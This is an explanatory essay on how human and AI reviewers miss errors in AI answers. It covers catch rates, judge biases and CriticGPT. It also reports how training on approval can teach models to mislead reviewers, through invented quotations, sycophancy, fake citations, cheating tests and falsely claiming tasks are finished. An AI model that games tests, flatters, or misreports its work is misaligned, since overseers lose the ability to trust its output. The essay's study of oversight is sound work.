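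Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to notice. While developing their list of errors, the researchers asked a model how the makers of a microphone had tested its performance. The model correctly named four measurements but left out the calibration settings and test conditions, without which the results are easy to misread. The person who wrote the microphone paper knew what was missing. Anyone else would have had to read the paper to find out, and people usually ask a model so that they don't have to.

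Eight of the ten scientists noticed, without prompting, that an answer about their own work had missed a paper's main point. But one scientist worried that readers who didn't know the papers couldn't tell when the model had ignored an important section. Rubrics such as HealthBench's reduce this problem.

### Counting flags

Suppose an evaluator compares two models by having experts read 1,000 answers from each and flag the ones that contain errors. If the experts perform as they did in EduPanel, catching 44% of errors and flagging 10% of sound answers, the results would be as follows:

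| Answers with errors | Real errors flagged | Sound answers flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 88 | 80 | 168 | 52% |
| 100 | 44 | 90 | 134 | 33% |
| 50 | 22 | 95 | 117 | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

A model with 200 errors gets only 1.4 times as many flags as a model with 50, despite making four times as many errors. The better model looks only slightly better because most of its flags are false alarms. The number of false alarms hardly changes as the model improves, and even a model with no errors would get 100 flags.

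The flags also become less useful for finding and fixing errors. Of the 117 flags for the better model, only 22 mark real errors. If a specialist needed 25 minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 49 hours, and the other 28 errors would remain unflagged. If two readers examined every answer independently and a flag from either counted, they would catch about 34 errors instead of 22, but they would also raise about 180 false alarms instead of 95.

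An evaluator who knows both rates can correct for them. If N is the number of answers, F the number of flags, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, the estimated number of answers with errors is:

(F − aN) / (c − a)

For the better model this gives (117 − 100) / 0.34 = 50 errors, which is correct. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 12%, the experts would raise 136 flags, and an evaluator who assumed 10% would estimate 106 errors. If the true rate were 8%, they would raise 98 flags, and the same evaluator would estimate −6 errors.

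Assuming the wrong catch rate also distorts the estimate. If the 50 remaining errors are subtle and experts catch only 29% of them, the evaluator would count about 110 flags and estimate that 28 errors remain. The model would appear to have improved much more than it had.

Chance makes small improvements hard to detect even when both rates are known. Cutting the errors from 50 to 25 would reduce the expected number of flags from 117 to about 109, but the difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 14. With 100 answers per model instead of 1,000, even the difference in flags between 200 and 50 errors per thousand would be only about as large as its standard error. These calculations optimistically assume that the same rates apply to every answer, but readers probably do worse on long and technical ones.

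### Mathematics and code

Experts have also missed errors in mathematics and programming, where right and wrong are usually clearer. Later audits found such errors in FrontierMath's hardest tier and SWE-bench Verified. Because people wrote these problems, the audits don't directly measure how well experts read AI-written proofs or programs. They also don't show what share of errors experts catch, because the number they removed before release is unknown.

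Mathematicians and programmers can avoid some of this reading. When a computer checks a proof, as with Epoch's Erdős problems, nobody has to search the argument for a gap, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Programmers can run tests, but a program may pass all of them and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test. No comparable check exists for a letter to a landlord or for most of the advice people ask for.

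### How much accuracy experts can recover

Experts may be better at catching natural errors than studies with planted errors suggest. Huang and colleagues designed their errors to be plausible, whereas a natural error might be easier to catch because it conflicts with something else in the report. However, they based the alterations on mistakes that models had made in an earlier trial. Dong and colleagues' planted errors may even have been easier to catch than natural ones, because the team used only gaps of two points or more and discarded any error that a rater couldn't confirm from the video alone. Comparing planted and natural errors directly would require a complete list of the natural errors in a text, which researchers usually lack.

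Asking narrower questions can help a lot. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists first comment freely on the answers, then work through a list of questions about specific kinds of fault. Only one scientist identified invented citation details in the first part, while eight did in the second. The scientists had been able to check the references from the start but mostly had not thought to do so.

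Some of that gain could have come from the second look itself, since no group reviewed the answers twice without the list. But in the second part the scientists found few new examples of faults they had already been looking for, such as misreadings of a paper, which suggests that the specific questions mattered. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, which is now old and relatively weak, so newer assistants may invent fewer references.

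A checklist also directs attention only to the faults on it. The scientists found invented equations and technical claims that the list didn't cover, because the researchers hadn't seen them when they wrote the questions. Several scientists already found the long list tiring, and a longer one would be more so.

The wording of the question matters in visual search as well. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment that eliminated the prevalence effect by having people choose the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers then asked whether the chosen item was a target. Asking a reviewer to name the most doubtful sentence in a report might therefore improve the search, but the reviewer could still accept that sentence too readily.

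DeepFact's audits suggest that experts can recover much of their accuracy with moderate extra time. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over the three audits, which together took about half as much expert time as the first unaided reading. A specific objection with a source attached gives the expert one thing to check instead of a whole literature. But the students also had more time and saw the same sentences repeatedly. Because no group reread the sentences without a model's help, the study can't show how much the objections, the extra time and the repetition each contributed.

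This kind of audit depends on the model's objections being right. In the first round, the student and the model were both wrong about 16 of the hidden sentences, and all 16 verdicts stayed wrong.

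## How training on approval makes the remaining errors harder to see

Developers use reviewers' verdicts to train assistants as well as to compare them. If a reviewer misses an error in an answer, RLHF treats the answer as good and makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. Since training reduces only the errors that reviewers catch, the ones they miss make up a larger share of those that remain.

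### What selection does to 100 answers

Suppose that of an assistant's 100 answers, 70 are right, 20 are plainly wrong and 10 are subtly wrong. Reviewers reject the plain errors and approve everything else. If training eliminates the rejected kinds of answer and favours the approved kinds equally, the next 100 answers will have the same proportions as the 80 approved ones, about 87.5% right and 12.5% subtly wrong.

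The error rate has fallen from 30% to 12.5%, which helps anyone who uses the answers unchecked. But the reviewers, who flagged 20 answers in the first batch and caught two thirds of the errors, flag none in the second. The model now looks flawless to them, even though one answer in eight is wrong.

Training rarely goes that far, because RLHF penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. With the usual penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If approval earns a reward of 1 and rejection earns 0, approved answers gain a factor of e^(1/β) over rejected ones. The table shows the example for several values of that factor:

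| Factor gained by approved answers | Right | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | Error rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 70 | 20 | 10 | 30% | 67% |
| 3 | 80.8 | 7.7 | 11.5 | 19.2% | 40% |
| 10 | 85.4 | 2.4 | 12.2 | 14.6% | 17% |
| No limit | 87.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5% | 0% |

Real training adjusts the model on individual questions, and those changes carry over to new questions in ways this formula leaves out, so the numbers illustrate only the direction of the effect.

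Someone who already has every answer reviewed gains much less from training than the error rate suggests. Before training, 10 of the 80 approved answers were wrong, also 12.5%. Training saves this user from discarding 20 answers but doesn't make the approved ones more reliable.

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they tire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tired overseers quickly approve fluent explanations, and that training on those approvals favours confident summaries that are easy to skim. If tired reviewers in the example also missed 5 of the 20 plain errors, full selection would leave an error rate of 15 in 85, or 17.6%.

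### Selection and persuasion

Each error in this example, such as a wrong date that fooled the reviewers, is as hard to spot after training as it was before. Persuasion is different because the model presents wrong answers in a new way. It might support one with an invented statistic, and reviewers then approve some answers they would previously have rejected.

Selecting answers by approval can make a model more persuasive. If a few wrong answers happen to contain invented statistics and reviewers approve those answers more often, training will favour invented statistics. One way to tell how far this has gone is to check whether the new approvals go to right or wrong answers. In the example, approvals rise from 80 to 100, and 17.5 of the extra 20 go to right answers. If a model is mainly becoming more persuasive, most of the extra approvals will go to wrong answers.

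Training a model to persuade doesn't necessarily make its errors harder to see. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in historical London trials and rewarded them almost entirely for moving another model, the juror, towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. When the same model checked claims from different stages of training, it recognised the later inventions more easily. This is probably because inventing evidence tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief, so training did little to favour subtle inventions over obvious ones. Training should make errors harder to see only if the judge rejects the obvious ones.

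### Testing the effect on people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test with human reviewers. In the reading task, a model was given a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and it chose one and argued for it. The 35 reviewers, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

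The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. Reviewers then judged answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

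The answers barely became more accurate, but reviewers approved more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from evaluations of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's summary reports increases of 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved about 60% more wrong answers in each case.

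Selection alone would also raise these rates, since the errors it leaves are the convincing ones. The total number of approvals is more informative. If accuracy stayed constant, every additional mistaken verdict was either a wrong answer approved or a right answer rejected. The increase in wrong answers approved is therefore half the sum of two published figures, the rise in approvals and the rise in mistaken verdicts. Per 100 answers, this gives:

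| | Extra approvals | Of right answers | Of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection example | +20.0 | +17.5 | +2.5 |
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | +1.0 | +8.4 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 0 | +14.3 |

Nearly all the new approvals went to wrong answers, so these models had become more persuasive, and their answers suggest how. The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so reviewers relied on tests instead. One of its programs passed every test a reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the reviewer wrote.

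Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. But three minutes is far too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so the reading figures apply to people who can check only a few sentences.

### What survives the re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (LessWrong, December 2025; later published at ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models were trained without the passage, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The answering model received only the opening of the passage, cut to fewer than 500 tokens. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training,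 the model answered "A" almost every time or "B" almost every time.

They then repaired the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the answering model reason before it chose. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original set-up had produced no gain. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or the prompts.

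In a reply included in the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, because real reviewers can't check long documents in a few minutes, and that they never directly rewarded deceiving people. They also say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, so they shorten them.

This is a reasonable defence of hiding the passage from the reward model, but not of hiding it from the model that answers. A reviewer may skip a long contract, but an assistant asked to summarise it normally has the text. A model that can't find the right answer can gain more approval only by arguing better, so the design nearly guaranteed the result. The reading experiment is still informative about questions where neither the model nor the reviewer knows the truth, but it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

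The programming result is more reliable. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, although about a third were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they explored this task only briefly. They didn't repeat the study with human reviewers, so nobody has shown how people would judge answers from the repaired reading model, though the original human judgments aren't in dispute.

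Later experiments support the weaker claim that training on approval can increase both misleading content and satisfaction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about selling products, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

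*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models before and after the training stages that turn a base model into an assistant. On 900 questions about law, science and medicine, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model, given only surface features of the citations and not whether they existed, chose the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

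Those figures don't prove that reward caused the inventions. Assistants follow instructions better than base models, so a request for sources may lead them to produce some. Naboulsi had also predicted that inventions would increase most where they were most tempting, but they didn't. Reward remains a possible cause, and testing this would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

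### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents a case of flattery rather than factual error. An update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more eager to please, and it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also thought user ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

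Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a syndicated New York Times report, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the formal release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers, and it decided to release the model.

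OpenAI began the release on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the 27th, it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behavior. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. OpenAI has called the decision to launch a mistake and said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

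The user trials were a weak check because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. If users like flattery, a reward based on their ratings produces more of it, and the added flattery then looks like an improvement in a trial based on their preferences. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't depend on whether they enjoyed the answers.

A small experiment suggests that users often can't recognise sycophancy even when they can compare two chatbots. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Only seven could describe the difference in terms related to sycophancy, and participants gave both chatbots equally high ratings for helpfulness and reliability.

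This episode is only partial evidence for the selection effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that isolated the user ratings. The flattery was also obvious enough for the company to recognise within days of a full release, whereas a wrong figure in a medical answer might never be as obvious.

### Errors in research written by AI

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies the selection argument to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. Under several proposals, AI agents would do a growing share of this work and help judge whether the next, more capable model is safe. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

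Their argument concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably, such as deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much larger one. If developers train agents on human verdicts about such tasks, the agents will make errors that people tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why these errors would be harder to find than those in human research:

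- Training shapes AI research to win approval more strongly than anything shapes human research.
- Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistake. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
- Agents that share training data and methods tend to make the same errors.
- Agents produce more work than people can review carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

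The first reason follows from the selection example, if developers do train on approval for these tasks. Human researchers also face selection, since journals publish what reviewers like and scientists learn to write for those reviewers. But a scientist receives perhaps a few hundred reviews in a career, while a training run can use many thousands of verdicts and adjust the model after each batch.

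Unfamiliarity is a weaker reason why reviewers miss errors. They would easily catch the file name once they knew to look for it, and a checklist could include it. Reviewers miss an error because it is unfamiliar mainly the first few times, which is serious only if one early mistake can be disastrous.

The evidence for shared errors is better. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that different models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so as models become more capable. A small chance of a shared flaw can matter more than the number of studies. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 million. If there is also a 5% chance that all ten miss it because they rely on the same false assumption, the chance is at least 1 in 20. Bowkis and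 colleagues acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too, and give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible ether.

Experiments eventually corrected that belief, and Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic for this reason. Much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues reply that correction comes too late if the mistake leads a company to release a dangerous model. Both points seem right, but they apply to different parts of the work. Another team can find an error by rerunning an experiment on a small model, but nobody can safely rerun the decision to release a model that might be dangerous.

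Current models provide mixed evidence. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models can recognise that a problem has no solution and still report it as solved. These faults are serious, but Bowkis and colleagues concede that reviewers can find many of them quite easily. Their claim that AI errors will become harder to find than human ones is still a prediction. Testing it would require reviewers to look for known errors in AI-written and human-written papers without knowing which were which.

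### Training on outcomes that a program can check

When a program checks the results during training, an answer with a subtle error gets no reward if it fails the check, however convincing it looks. In the example with 100 answers, a check that caught all the plain errors and half of the 10 subtle ones would leave 5 errors among 75 answers, or 6.7% instead of 12.5%, though the human reviewers would still catch none of those 5.

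Wen and colleagues tested this remedy by training models on true correctness instead of approval. Accuracy improved, and reviewers' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under training on approval. In the reading task, the explanations didn't improve, because the reward depended only on the chosen option. Reviewers often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. An assistant trained this way may be right more often and still explain its answers badly.

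A check also has to cover what users need. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, automated tests determined the reward, but only the two easiest tests were used, and the resulting errors fooled more people. Better tests can have gaps too, and Naboulsi cites two examples. Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 benchmark tasks and found that 16% were exploitable. Ren and colleagues (2026) studied right answers reached by invalid shortcuts and found that the share of such answers rose from 2.2% on easy science and mathematics problems to 37.4% on the hardest set.

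When no program can check a task, developers have to hope that good habits carry over from tasks that a program can check. Models trained heavily on checkable problems also write well, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may come from training on human feedback, since people can judge writing fairly reliably. They add that developers can't measure how well honesty or care carries over to a task they can't evaluate. A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay makes the related point about incentives that progress in making AI more capable eventually appears in objective measures such as revenue, whereas people have to judge for themselves whether a model is safe.

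Many everyday requests mix the two kinds of work. A program could check that every law cited in the tenant's letter exists and that the dates are right. But a reader would usually still have to notice if the letter overstated the landlord's duties or left out a step the tenant must take first.

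## Using models to help or replace the human judge

Another language model can do some of the reading that no ordinary program can. It can take the reader's place or point out possible faults, and developers use three main arrangements:

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge comparing answers | A request and two answers | The better answer, or a tie | How often it picks the same winner as people |
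| Model judge applying a rubric | A request, one answer and an expert's criteria | A verdict on each criterion, added up into a score | How often its verdicts match those of experts |
| Critique model | A request and one answer | A list of possible faults for a person to weigh | Its catch rate on known errors, and how many faults it invents |

A judge that compares responses would only pick one of two versions of the tenant's letter. A judge with a housing adviser's rubric might report that the letter includes a deadline but no request for a written reply. A critique model might flag the landlord's legal deadline as wrong, leaving the adviser to check it.

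### Comparing two answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used MT-Bench to test whether a model could replace human voters. They gave GPT-4 a question and two answers, and had it write an explanation before naming a winner or a tie. They also collected about 3,000 votes on the same questions and answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

| Verdicts counted | GPT-4 and a person agree | Two people agree | Chance |
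|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The 85% agreement figure became a standard argument for model judges, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons, including many of the close ones. Agreement also depended on which models were being compared, ranging from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge makes fewer careless choices than a person does. Suppose each person independently has the same chance of picking the answer that most people would pick. If two people agree 81% of the time, that chance is about 89%, and a judge that agrees with individual voters 85% of the time picks the majority answer about 94% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority answer would agree with individual voters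 only 89% of the time.

Newer model judges score about the same on this test. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 of them in the spring of 2026. The judges matched people's votes 79% to 85% of the time, excluding ties, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap between percentage agreement and kappa to chance, which seems wrong. If both verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and kappa appears to include. GPT-4's 66% agreement from 2023, with a chance rate of 33%, gives a kappa of 0.49, close to the best of the 2026 judges.

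### Order, length and familiar style

A model judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict was consistent only 65% of the time. An early version of Claude was consistent 24% of the time and mostly chose whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

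Some judges no longer need this much, but others do. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's choices differed from an even split between the two positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were off by less than half a percentage point, GPT-5.4 by 8 points and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen was also among the most repeatable judges, giving nearly the same verdicts each time. Repeatability is a poor test on its own, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

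To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In the 2026 tests, the difference in length between two answers barely correlated with any judge's verdict. That is encouraging, but a correlation can't separate a preference for padding from a preference for answers that are longer because they say more. Repeating the padding test on current judges would show whether they prefer padded answers.

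Model judges may also favour their own writing. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to be sure of the cause. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work which found that judges recognise and favour their own text, and also favour any text that resembles what they would write. A developer that grades its assistant with a model from the same family should therefore expect inflated scores.

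GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong solution to a math problem that it could solve when asked separately, and of its biases this one most resembles a human weakness. On ten problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, it did so in 14 of 20 trials. Having it work through the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, but it often copied the mistake it had just read. Having it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then giving it that solution as a reference for grading, reduced them to three.

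### Applying an expert's rubric

A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with a series of narrower questions, and model judges agree with people much more often on these. *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, applies GDPval's agreement measure to pass-or-fail verdicts on single criteria. Its automated judge agreed with experts 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 99.8%. GDPval's grader, which chose between two whole pieces of work, agreed with experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts for GDPval and don't regard their grader as a full substitute.

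The high agreement in *MKA* exceeds the 57.6% expected by chance, probably because the criteria were specific enough to leave little room for disagreement. When the judge wrongly failed a piece of work, it had often required exact wording where an expert would not have, or had inspected an interactive product's code without running it.

Agreement on each criterion doesn't show that the criteria are the right ones. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators independently wrote rubrics for the same questions. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by 3.6 criteria on average. The automated judge's scores correlated with people's scores at only 0.54 and were within ten percentage points of them in 40% of cases, but two people's scores were that close in only 47% of cases.

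The judge in that test was 6.4 points more lenient than people. Other judges are far harsher. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compares model graders with the teaching assistants who had marked student projects out of 100:

| Grader | Average difference from teaching assistants | Correlation with their marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48 | 0.61 |
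| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6 | 0.46 |

Opus's ranking of the projects was closest to the teaching assistants', although its marks were 41 points lower. Haiku's average mark was closest to theirs, but its ranking was the least similar. A constant difference in marks doesn't affect a ranking of assistants, but it would ruin a test with a pass mark. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had a slightly different rubric and no report on whether the students' code ran.

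The marks alone also can't show whether the teaching assistants were generous or overlooked faults, or whether the models were pedantic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of pedantry in essay marking, where models gave lower scores than human graders did and took off points for small errors that the human graders gave little weight.

### CriticGPT

A critique model comments on an answer, and a person still judges it. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques in 2022. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI extended the idea by training a critique model for harder, real-world tasks. They wanted to help the contractors whose ratings trained ChatGPT, because they expected even experts to lose the ability to judge its answers reliably.

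The researchers needed programs with known errors to train their critic, CriticGPT. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to favour bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three tries. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. They knew where the bug was, so they only had to check which critiques mentioned it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

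In one example, CriticGPT found a flaw in ChatGPT's code for a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept files in similarly named folders, such as "/safedir_old".

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed programs without help. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals.

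McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the models beat the contractors, in order of importance. People made fewer comments when they worked alone, they often didn't know the software libraries involved, and some of the bugs were very hard. CriticGPT also had an advantage from training on inserted bugs, but ChatGPT beat the contractors without that training, and the preference for bugs that critics had missed worked against the models. The result therefore looks sound for this kind of reviewer and for short programs. The researchers admit that some people could have done better.

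Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own reviews but more than the unassisted ones. In a separate comparison reported in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second contractor preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of the time.

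The contractors in these teams mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, often deleting them but less often adding their own. The teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone, so when CriticGPT missed a bug, the team was likely to miss it too.

The researchers could also adjust how many problems CriticGPT reported. It produced 28 candidate critiques, and a formula chose among them by taking the reward model's score for each and adding a bonus for every passage the critique flagged. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues couldn't say which setting was best for training an assistant, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process at each setting. For the same reason, they never tested whether an assistant trained on critic-assisted ratings turned out better. They assumed that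 catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could also introduce consistent biases.

### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate trial without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless.

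The 24% and 6% rates come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that the critique made reviewers four times as likely to find a fault. The 24% covers only flawless answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers flawless answers in general. If CriticGPT flags 250 of 1,000 flawless answers and reviewers downgrade 24% of those, they downgrade 60, or 6% of the 1,000, the same rate as without critiques. If it flags 800, they downgrade 192, or 19%. The comparison means little unless we know what share of flawless answers CriticGPT flagged.

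Reviewers with a critique had also just read an argument that the answer was faulty, so some may have accepted a complaint they would have dismissed after checking it. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes made mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented. A fairer experiment would take only flagged answers, show the critique to a random half of the reviewers, and have a specialist settle disagreements. The existing result still shows that a critic can direct attention to faulty answers that passed a first review, which is useful when nobody can read everything twice.

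### Planted errors in research papers

Critique models now review whole research papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies, and could not afford to have people check them. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they listed types of errors and measured how often different models detected known errors of those types.

When a paper contained a single error, the first reasoning models caught it around 30% of the time. About eighteen months later, by February 2026, the best models caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. The lowest price at which a model could catch half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. But catch rates were lower when a paper contained several errors, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person still needed to read.

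Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, the best of eleven systems, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

The tests behind Litvak's 71% and the 99% in economics differed in several ways. Codex 5.6 Sol is newer than any model Litvak tested, and each psychology paper had ten planted errors instead of one. Litvak also made the test harder because models had caught nearly all the errors in a first version. The share of planted errors that a model catches depends heavily on who planted them and how hard they tried to hide them.

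The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would have asked for these statements, because readers need them to judge whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Human readers also miss omissions, so giving a human reviewer a model's help may be least useful for finding them.

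Pooling the eleven systems helped less than it would have if they had missed errors independently. In that case, at the rates Litvak reports, all eleven would have missed about 1 error in 6,500. In fact, no system caught 7 in 100. Some errors are evidently hard for every current model, and running more models of the same kind won't find them.

### False alarms

Neither headline catch rate comes with a matching false-alarm rate. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but they did this for Codex 5.5, the best detector when they began that part of the study. Their check doesn't show how many false alarms accompany the 99% catch rate. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers while catching its 71 errors. The other comments may identify real faults in the original papers or be false alarms, and an author would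 have to read about 51 comments per paper to find out.

This affects how much weight to give surveys of error. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in The Economist in which an AI verifier found errors in all of the 1,000 AI-written economics papers, and at least one severe error in 842 of them. False alarms would make those figures too high, but the verifier could also have missed some errors, since catch rates fall when a paper contains several. In the same report, the company Refine used several models to check 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals, and a person then reviewed the serious errors. About one paper in ten had a grave error. Comparing the two results closely is risky because the methods differed.

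Older models could mark far too many errors or far too few. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had models and crowd workers mark errors in short descriptions of hotels. GPT-4o marked 556 passages, compared with about 320 for each set of crowd workers, and often gave nonsensical reasons. Another model, o3-mini, marked very few, but most of those were right.

A second model can screen the flags before a person sees them. *CAPE* (2025) reports that this reduced the rate of invented issues from 19% to 4%. A screening model may also throw out real errors, so a developer should measure the catch rate again after adding one.

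### When people's mistakes become the standard

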